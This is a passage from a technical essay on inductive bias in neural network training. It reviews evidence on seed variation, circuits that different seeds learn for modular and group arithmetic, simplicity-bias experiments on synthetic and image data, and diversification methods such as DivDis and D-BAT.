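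Random sampling also can't reach trained language models, because the chance of drawing one is too small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated this chance for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They started from the trained weights, moved in random directions until the predictions changed by a set amount, and used the distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region. They estimated that a random draw has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in that region.

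That probability corresponds to a complexity of about 1.2 billion bits. An error of one part in a million would be 1,200 bits, more than enough to hide the difference between two rules. The actual error could be far larger, since the simplest version of the method usually gives probabilities that are millions of orders of magnitude too small, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their improved version comes to the true value. They could still detect large differences. An image network that they had trained to generalise badly ended up in a smaller region than a normal one, as expected under a simplicity prior.

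They consider it "likely false" that real training samples from the full posterior. They find it more reasonable that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the initial distribution, even if training doesn't sample fairly inside it. If each rule had its own region, this weaker claim would be enough for how seeds split between rules to reflect the prior.

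None of these experiments sampled functions around the weights of a pretrained language model, so they don't measure the conditional prior that applies to the 100 BERT runs. They also don't show that the same bias drives larger models. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias at initialisation.

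## Circuits reverse-engineered from different seeds

Random sampling identifies a network by its answers, so it can't show whether two networks reach the same answers by the same steps. If training strongly favoured the shortest algorithm, runs that give identical answers should also use the same steps. Researchers can check this in small networks by working out what the weights compute. A circuit is a set of parts that does one job together, and "universality" is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks form similar circuits.

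### Adding by rotation

Much of this work uses modular addition. Modulo 12, 5 + 9 = 2, because 14 is two more than 12. One way to compute this is to add angles on a clock face. With the numbers 0 to 11 spaced 30° apart, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

Other spacings work too. At 150° per number, 5 lands on 30° and 9 on 270°. These angles add up to 300°, where 2 lands. The frequency of a circle is the number of full turns it takes to place all the numbers, so a spacing of 30° has frequency 1 and a spacing of 150° has frequency 5.

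A network receives each number as an arbitrary label and has to discover the circles in training. It usually learns several, with different frequencies. For inputs a and b modulo n, a circle of frequency k adds roughly this amount to the score of each candidate answer c:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

The right answer gets the maximum on every circle, while a wrong answer may come close on one circle but rarely on all of them.

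### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to combine the points for a and b. The Clock algorithm adds their angles. This requires multiplication, since cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v, and a Transformer's attention layer can multiply.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. For 5 and 9, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°. For 0 and 2, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, and doubling also gives 60°. All pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Finding the right line requires only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units.

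This method fails for opposite points. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza score therefore has an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|, which is small when the two points are nearly opposite. Using several circles compensates for this. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. "Distance irrelevance" is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends mainly on the distance between a and b, as in the Pizza. "Gradient symmetricity" is near 100% if small changes to either input affect the output in the same way. The Clock's multiplication prevents this symmetry. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and 99%, and their Clock network scored 0.85 and 33%.

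They then trained networks to add modulo 59 and kept those with perfect accuracy on held-out sums. They report proportions of runs but not the total number. The main variable was how much the network could use its learned attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with more learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock.

This is mostly a difference between architectures, so it is weak evidence about variation between seeds. But chance did play some part. Networks with full attention usually learn the Clock at ordinary widths, but the group found a Pizza after several tries with very wide ones. Only 34% of the group's one-layer networks had the clear circles that the comparison requires, and the group did not explain the rest.

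### One family of solutions, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, give clearer evidence about seeds. They studied groups, which are sets of operations with a rule for combining any two into a third. One such group, S5, contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A representation of a group assigns each operation a matrix, so that multiplying two operations' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For example, the matrices that rotate a clock face by whole hours represent addition modulo 12.

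In the algorithm they propose, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate c. They identified it in four ways:

- The network's outputs matched the scores that the algorithm predicts.
- The input and output weights contained the expected matrices.
- The neurons computed the matrix product.
- Removing the predicted parts ruined performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

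Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 seeds on S5, plus four seeds of two architectures on each of seven groups. The networks consistently used the same algorithm, but the representations varied with the seed, a pattern the researchers call weak universality. S5 has six basic representations, apart from a trivial one. Most runs learned two of them, typically a one-dimensional one that records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" one. Some runs learned others or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

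Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but found only a loose tendency. A second four-dimensional representation performs better than the standard representation for the same total weight size, yet fewer runs learned it. This is evidence against a sharp preference for small weights. It is weaker evidence against simplicity priors in general, because Chughtai and colleagues say it is unclear which representation is least complex for a network.

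The algorithm also proved harder to identify than it first seemed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered the same kind of network on the same task and described a different algorithm, which breaks the arithmetic down using smaller groups inside the main one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed and combined the two accounts.

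Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, three times faster than trying every input. For 45% of their S5 networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The two teams had apparently described different aspects of the same algorithm. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks, so the combined explanation may still be incomplete.

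### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are also versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 5 + 9 modulo 12 can be found from the remainders when 14 is divided by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both is 2, so the answer is 2.

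When the numbers modulo 12 are placed on a circle, frequency 4 puts 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the same point, so it shows only the remainder after division by 3. Frequency 3 does the same for division by 4. With a prime modulus such as 59, no frequency puts different numbers at exactly the same point, but each still puts some of them close together, in clusters that McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a cluster, and several frequencies together single out one number. In their model, about ln n random frequencies, or about four for n = 59, have an even chance of clearly separating the right answer from all the others.

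They tested each network by fitting sine waves to each neuron's activity, replacing the neuron with the fitted waves and checking that the network still answered every sum correctly. They ran ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, with one to four layers. A combination passed only if all ten networks did, and a large share of combinations passed. In Transformers, the layers after the first needed a more complicated wave. To measure how well single waves fit, they also trained 500 networks for each of three architectures at each of four widths.

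The agreement is partly because the description is broad. It allows any frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sine-wave neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The experiments still establish that the neurons learn sine waves, which could have turned out false.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, and used 100 seeds per model to compare the shapes that the neurons' activity forms. They also examined the original Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found that its first layer of neurons contained the disc of midpoints that is supposed to identify a Pizza.

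However, they still measured some difference between networks with and without learned attention. The statistical distance between the two on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which they label a "very strong difference". The most different pair of architectures had a distance of 1.35. The two kinds of network seem to share a first step and differ in how they use it. Whether they run one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the definition of an algorithm is.

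*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) marks this distinction by using "algorithm" for the procedure and "circuit" for the way neurons carry it out. On addition modulo 31, every training method that led to delayed generalisation produced the same wave-based algorithm, and none produced the Pizza. This fits the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found no disc in networks that, like these, receive the two numbers side by side.

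The circuits differed in size. Sager and colleagues calculated the effective number of neurons from the total size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

With a standard method, 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer were effectively in use. Making the learning signal equally strong for every neuron raised the number to 254. The number varied little between seeds. The smaller circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, and the larger ones withstood the loss of neurons better, so a difference between circuits that doesn't show in their answers can still affect how they respond to later changes.

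### How many solutions are there?

A task can have as few as one solution or as many as there are runs. For addition modulo 59 with four frequencies, the number varies as follows.

| What the description includes | Possible solutions | Do two runs agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Practically unlimited | No |
| Which four frequencies the network uses | 23,751 | Rarely |
| Clock or Pizza | 2 | Usually, if the architecture is the same |
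| Sine waves of several frequencies | 1 | Nearly always |

The second row follows from there being 29 distinct frequencies, since k and 59 − k give mirror-image circles. Training has almost no bias judged by that row, but an extremely sharp one judged by the last.

Disagreement about frequencies isn't evidence against a sharp prior, because all the frequencies are equally simple for the network, though a programmer might call frequency 1 simpler than frequency 17. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant turns one correct sum into another and changes one frequency into another. The initial weights are distributed the same way for all 59 labels, so this relabelling doesn't change the prior probability. Every set of four frequencies has 28 exact counterparts, so even under an infinitely steep prior, two runs would agree on the set at most one time in 29. *Probability-Signature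 Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a wide enough network can add correctly with any non-zero frequencies.

Language models present the same difficulty. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten versions of Pythia-160m that differ only in seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, and all ten models were 91% to 99% accurate. A set of attention heads counted as sufficient if it carried the answer on at least 90% of prompts, and a different threshold could change the counts. One head was sufficient in two of the models, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the last model, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. There is more agreement at a coarser level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on the Pythia models in which individual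 parts changed during training while the overall algorithm remained stable and tended to recur in models of other sizes.

The tools researchers use to describe a network can themselves create disagreement. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into a chosen number of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 91.8% of their features when each had 512, but only 54.5% when each had 32,768. Only the autoencoder's seed changed, so none of this disagreement came from the network under study. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the features that rarely match concentrate in lower-dimensional subspaces, and those subspaces recur from run to run.

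### Disagreement that no description removes

Arguing from internal differences between networks that the simplicity prior is shallow requires a reason for choosing one level of description over another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines two networks as sharing an interpretation if the same program is a causal abstraction of both. Roughly, this means that changing a step in the program has the same effect as changing the matching part of either network. But someone still has to choose the program, and a program with the single step "add modulo 59" would match every network that adds correctly.

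Internal differences between networks also aren't evidence about a prior over functions. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 possible inputs, and all networks that answer every one correctly compute the same function. Even if the posterior gave that function a probability of 100%, the networks could compute it with different circuits. The differences could count only against a sharp prior over algorithms, and such a prior requires a way to tell algorithms apart.

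Out-of-distribution behaviour avoids this problem because the answers differ. If one network begins a question with "Does" and another begins it with "Doesn't", they compute different functions at any level of description. A rule has to predict a network's answers, so no single rule fits both. "Move an auxiliary to the front" describes both networks only because it doesn't specify which auxiliary. The number of rules among many runs can still depend on how finely one sorts them, as with the partial checks in the bracket task, but the sorting doesn't affect whether two runs disagree. Internal differences are more informative when they predict such disagreements, as some attention heads did in the bracket networks.

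## Runs that agree and methods that make them disagree

On some tasks, networks trained from different seeds agree even on unfamiliar inputs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data in which a simple cue and more complex ones predicted the label equally well. The networks used only the simple cue. This result is the best evidence so far for a sharp preference among rules that fit the training data. Other groups then developed training methods that make networks learn the cues they would normally ignore.

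### One threshold or four

Each example in the main synthetic data set is a list of 50 numbers. One is a linear feature, on which a single threshold separates the two classes. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab" feature, on which the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 features is enough to classify every example. Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. The complexity is one for the linear feature and four for a 5-slab feature.

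Another data set has one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. In the image data, each example is a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph, and a zero always comes with a car and a one always with a truck.

To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link to the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

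| Simplest feature | Other features | Score with the simplest shuffled | Score with all the others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab | 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks made no use of the more complex features, although they could learn them. With the linear feature removed, they reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, and one of the image networks reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the size of the initial weights made no difference. Even with 249 complex features and one simple feature, the networks relied on the simple one.

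Shah and colleagues proved that almost every seed leads to this result for a stylised version of the data. A network with one hidden layer ends up with a large weight on the linear feature and an almost unchanged weight on a 3-slab feature. The probability of an exception shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made collages of four small images (a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle), where each image predicted the label. They trained five sets of 32 networks from different seeds. All 160 networks used only the digit and did no better than chance when another image carried the label. With no exceptions in 160 runs, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 2%, and the odds formula gives an effective gap of at least 5.7 bits.

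Shah and colleagues found that networks from different seeds relied on different features when the data had only 5-slab features, so that none was simpler than the others. Each network was about 75% accurate because the training set was small, and combining ten of them added about 20 points. On data with a noisy linear feature and 49 7-slab features, every network used the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so combining ten left accuracy at 75%. A steep prior predicts that runs will agree when one feature is simpler and split when all are tied.

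### A simple feature with thousands of exceptions

A further experiment makes it doubtful that a simplicity prior over complete functions causes the agreement. Shah and colleagues added less noise, so the linear feature was right for 95% of examples, while each 7-slab feature was right for all of them. They tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best for each network size. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Yet five of the six network sizes fitted more than 99% of the 40,000 training examples, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.

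The linear value gave no information about the label for about 4,000 training examples, so memorising those labels takes roughly 4,000 bits, at about one bit each. A 7-slab rule needs only five more thresholds than the linear rule and no stored labels, which adds 50 bits at ten bits per threshold. A prior with a = 1 over complete functions should therefore have favoured the slab rule overwhelmingly.

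A better explanation is that training finds the easiest feature first and then corrects its errors one by one. This process prefers simple features, but not necessarily simple functions. One could reply that memorising adds little complexity for a network with many spare weights, but then simplicity no longer means a short program.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of this kind use partly synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The experimenters also chose cues of clearly different difficulty. The results therefore show that runs can agree completely, but not how often they do so on data not designed for the purpose.

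### Making a second network disagree

Methods that look for the ignored cues train several networks, or several parts of one network, and reward them for fitting the same data in different ways. In the "blick" example, the training data contain only blue triangles, labelled "yes", and red squares, labelled "no". The rules "blue", "triangle", "blue and triangle" and "blue or triangle" all fit these data. If an ordinary network has learned "blue", these methods try to make another one learn a different rule.

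Teney and colleagues compare networks by their input gradients, which measure how much each part of the input affects the output. They train all the networks at once and penalise pairs whose gradients point the same way:

total loss = Σ (classification loss of network i) + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

gᵢ is the score that network i gives its preferred answer, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second sum covers all pairs of networks at all training examples. Suppose a network's score is w × colour + v × shape, where colour is 1 for blue, shape is 1 for a triangle, and both are otherwise 0. Its gradient is then the pair (w, v). If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, two networks that use only colour have a gradient product of 1, and two that weigh both cues equally have a product of 0.5. The product is zero only if one network uses colour alone and the other uses shape alone.

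Two other methods compare answers on unlabelled examples, such as blue squares and red triangles. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several output heads. Each head is a separate classifier that uses the same internal features. All of them have to fit the labelled data, and the loss adds the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data:

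I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))]

ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' answers, and the sum covers all combinations of answers. The result is zero when one head's answers reveal nothing about the other's. A further term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

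D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), rewards disagreement directly. It trains one network in the ordinary way and then a second with an extra loss on each unlabelled example:

A = −log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "yes". The bracket is the chance that they would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

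The table gives the losses for a second network when the first has learned "blue". The mutual information is calculated for unlabelled data in which all four kinds of object are equally common. For D-BAT, the unlabelled data contain only blue squares and red triangles, and the first network is certain of each answer while the second is 99% sure.

| Second network's rule | Blue square | Red triangle | Mutual information (bits) | D-BAT loss (nats) |
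|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yes | No | 1 | 4.6 |
| Blue and triangle | No | No | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| Blue or triangle | Yes | Yes | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| Triangle | No | Yes | 0 | 0.01 |

Both losses favour "triangle", although all four rules fit the labelled examples equally well. Pagliardini and colleagues prove the same result for D-BAT in a two-feature case like this one. The loss steers the second network towards whichever rule differs most from the first network's, so the second network is not an independent sample from the rules that fit.

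### Results against plain seeds

All three groups compared their method with networks that differed only in seed. The collage figures below are for the best of 32 networks on each test.

| Method | Test | Plain seeds | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | House numbers in the collage | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Gradient penalty | Clothing in the collage | 51.2% | 69.2% |
| Gradient penalty | Vehicles in the collage | 50.1% | 61.1% |
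| DivDis | Birds on mismatched backgrounds | 36.0% | 82.4% |
| D-BAT | Digits in random colours | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| D-BAT | Vehicles with random digits | 50.0% | 73.3% |

Chance is 10% for the coloured digits and 50% elsewhere. In the bird task, the training images show waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The score is the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. The 36.0% comes from training two plain networks and using a few labels to pick the better one, so labels alone don't explain DivDis's advantage.

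But two plain networks are too few to measure how often a rule appears. If 10% of seeds learned to recognise the bird itself, there would be an 81% chance that neither network did. The 160 plain collage networks are much better evidence that ordinary training concentrates on one cue.

Another weakness of the collages is that their cues aren't equally accurate on familiar data. For the small network that Teney and colleagues used, the digit alone gives 99.7% accuracy on new images and the vehicle alone gives 68.7%, so a network that learns the digit has also learned the better predictor. The noise-free slab data don't have this problem, because every feature supports perfect accuracy on new examples.

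The methods improved accuracy much less on more natural images. Teney and colleagues tested photographs of six activities whose usual background changed between training and test, such as climbing on rock in training and on ice in the test. The best of 64 plain networks scored 64.9%, and the best of 64 trained with the penalty scored 67.1%. On a test of recognising objects across visual styles, the scores were 82.9% and 84.2%. D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.4% to 51.1% on pictures of household and office items, which was within the margin of error, but from 80.3% to 93.1% on tumour images from a new hospital.

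The plain networks in the activity test also varied little, with the best of 64 scoring only 2.9 points above the average. But they were small classifiers on top of one frozen, pretrained network, so changing the seed affected only a small part of the system. The test also didn't isolate two rules, so networks with similar scores could have learned different rules.

The collage experiments also show that a penalty on similarity can produce many near-copies of one simple rule without producing a real alternative. When Teney and colleagues trained the networks one after another, each new network differed only slightly from the last. It might use a different pixel of the digit, but it never used a different image in the collage. Training all the networks together worked better.

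### Why the unlabelled data matter

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis and D-BAT depend heavily on the unlabelled data. Using the digit-and-vehicle images, the team varied how often the digit matched the vehicle in the unlabelled set. D-BAT worked best when the two never matched, and DivDis when they matched half the time. A method could lose up to 30 points of accuracy away from its best setting.

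The blick example shows the difference. If the unlabelled data contain only blue squares and red triangles, the "triangle" rule always gives the opposite answer to the "blue" rule. Each answer then determines the other, so the mutual information is one bit, and DivDis penalises "triangle" as heavily as a copy of "blue". If the data also include blue triangles and red squares, D-BAT rewards the second network for disagreeing with the first on those too, even though the labels require them to agree.

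The architecture and pretraining also matter. On the bird images and the pictures of household and office items, replacing the best model with the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points. No model was best on both, and a model's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of its score. Searching for more rules didn't make up for a poor choice of model. On the birds, D-BAT with the second-best model scored 57.1% with either two rules or five.

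Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone isn't enough to find a useful rule. For n unlabelled examples, one can construct 2n − 1 labellings such that every pair disagrees on at least half the examples and none beats chance. In practice, two networks are often enough to find a useful cue, so the second network's inductive bias must also be helping. The group measured this and found that the additional rules were still easy for the network to learn.

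Once the method has ruled out the digit, the network could give almost any pattern of answers on the unlabelled images, but it learns to classify them by the vehicle. This is evidence for a simplicity preference that extends beyond the favourite rule. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly describe D-BAT as searching among the few simplest hypotheses. The result gives a rough order of preference among the remaining rules, but it doesn't measure how much more probable the favourite was.

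Which shortcut a network tends to learn depends on its architecture. Benoit and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet (a standard image network) on the same images, and each tended to learn a different shortcut. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet. With another set, it reached 55.4% and 77.0%. Each design did well only when the unlabelled images contradicted the shortcut it tended to learn.

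D-BAT can also find an unhelpful alternative. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that it fails when telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones is easier than learning a new cue. The second network can then keep using colour on familiar images and give the opposite answer on unfamiliar ones. This is the favourite rule with an exception added, and it achieves a low loss without revealing anything about shape. Large networks find such solutions more easily, and the group reduced the weight of the extra loss to as little as a millionth for some of them.

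### Rare among random seeds but easy to reach

The need for these methods suggests that ordinary runs mostly learn the same rule, and baselines that change only the seed confirm this for the data sets with a planted cue. The methods' success also shows that other rules fit the training labels and that gradient descent can reach them from random weights. An inability to learn other rules therefore can't explain the agreement here, though it might for the one-layer bracket networks, which may have been unable to check nesting at all.

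But we can infer little from success about how probable the other rules were, because the extra loss changes the objective. In Bayesian terms, it acts like extra evidence. In the blick example, a second network that follows "blue" incurs an extra loss of 4.6 nats, or about 6.6 bits, for each unlabelled object. If that loss counts in full, 100 objects can outweigh a complexity gap of more than 600 bits. The experimenters often gave it much less weight, but a method that can overcome such gaps could succeed whether the prior is steep or shallow. Only the plain-seed runs measure the prior, and only to the extent that training samples from the posterior.

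A rule that almost never appears in ordinary runs can still be easy to reach. Suppose that all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same rule. No experiment with seeds would find the exception, but singling it out takes only about 50 bits of selection, which a simple change to training can supply. An experimenter could add a penalty on large weights for the first hundred steps and then remove it. This might move the network into a basin that it would almost never enter by chance, and it would stay there after the penalty was removed.

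Shah and colleagues tried this kind of intervention by changing the starting weights. They trained a network on 7-slab features alone, mixed its weights with random ones in various proportions, and continued training on data that also contained a linear feature. When at least half of the mixture was random, the network switched completely to the linear feature. With a larger share of slab-trained weights, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even a network that started with only slab-trained weights also came to use the linear feature. The slab rule is thus reachable and partly stable, although ordinary random starts don't lead to it.

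Whether these facts show high or low path dependence depends on how people define the term. A deliberate nudge changes the result of training, but chance events do not. Only chance variation counts as evidence against a sharp simplicity prior, because the prior concerns how often random starts lead to each rule. Agreement between seeds is weak reassurance for someone who wants to steer training or who worries that a small change in procedure could alter what a model learns.

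### Does a complexity gap explain which runs agree?

Perhaps these runs agree and grammar runs split because the rules differ more in simplicity in the image and slab tasks. The slab experiments support this, since runs split when the features were equally simple and agreed when the simplest feature needed two fewer thresholds than the others.

A rough calculation suggests how steep the preference is. The features range from −1 to 1, so placing a threshold to within 0.1 takes about 4.3 bits. A 7-slab rule has two more thresholds than a 5-slab rule, so it takes about 8.6 more bits to specify and, at a = 1, is about 1/400 as probable. With 49 such features available, roughly one run in nine should use a 7-slab feature. Shah and colleagues tried 12 combinations of optimiser and activation function, and shuffling the 5-slab feature always reduced the average score to about 0.5. Exceptions were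 therefore probably rarer than one in nine, so by this count the preference is at least as steep as a = 1.

For the LSTMs that Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained on counting tasks, the values of a were only about 0.1. The two estimates count bits differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that one value of a applies to every network and task. If steepness varies, closer agreement between runs could come from greater steepness as well as from a larger gap.

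A large gap in program length doesn't guarantee agreement on the simpler rule either. In the lookup-table experiments of Liška and colleagues, the two-step rule was more than 500 bits shorter than memorisation, yet fewer than 1% of runs applied it reliably. A gap can explain agreement only if it is measured by how easily the network learns each rule. The digits in the stacked images are extremely easy to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues note that the brightness of the middle pixels is enough to tell a zero from a one.

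The type of data also doesn't reliably predict which runs agree. Lee and colleagues altered MNLI so that negation words such as "never" were completely correlated with the label. Plain networks scored 22.8% (±2.5 points) on the worst combination of label and negation, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, while DivDis scored 71.5%. The plain networks clustered around a shortcut much as the image networks did, even though they were trained on text. The 100 BERT runs on HANS also consistently failed on passives, though they split on swapped sentences. D'Amour and colleagues found that image networks can disagree in medical imaging. Whether one cue is far easier than the rest seems to matter more than whether the input is a picture or a sentence.

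Differences in training time could account for some of the contrast. In most of their experiments, Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 passes through the data. Qin and colleagues' original question-formation runs would also have agreed if training had stopped when the loss levelled off, because the hierarchical answers came later. Some of the agreement on slabs and images might disappear with much longer training, although a loss close to zero creates little pressure for a network to switch to another cue.

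Researchers could use the slab features to separate these explanations. They could first measure how easily a network learns each feature on its own, using the description-length method of Marty and colleagues. They could then widen the complexity gap between the features in small steps, count how many seeds choose each feature, and continue some runs long after the loss has levelled off. The slab experiments so far have covered only ties and gaps of two or more linear pieces. If the complexity gap causes the agreement, the share of runs that choose the simpler feature should rise smoothly with the measured gap and stay the same in the longer runs.
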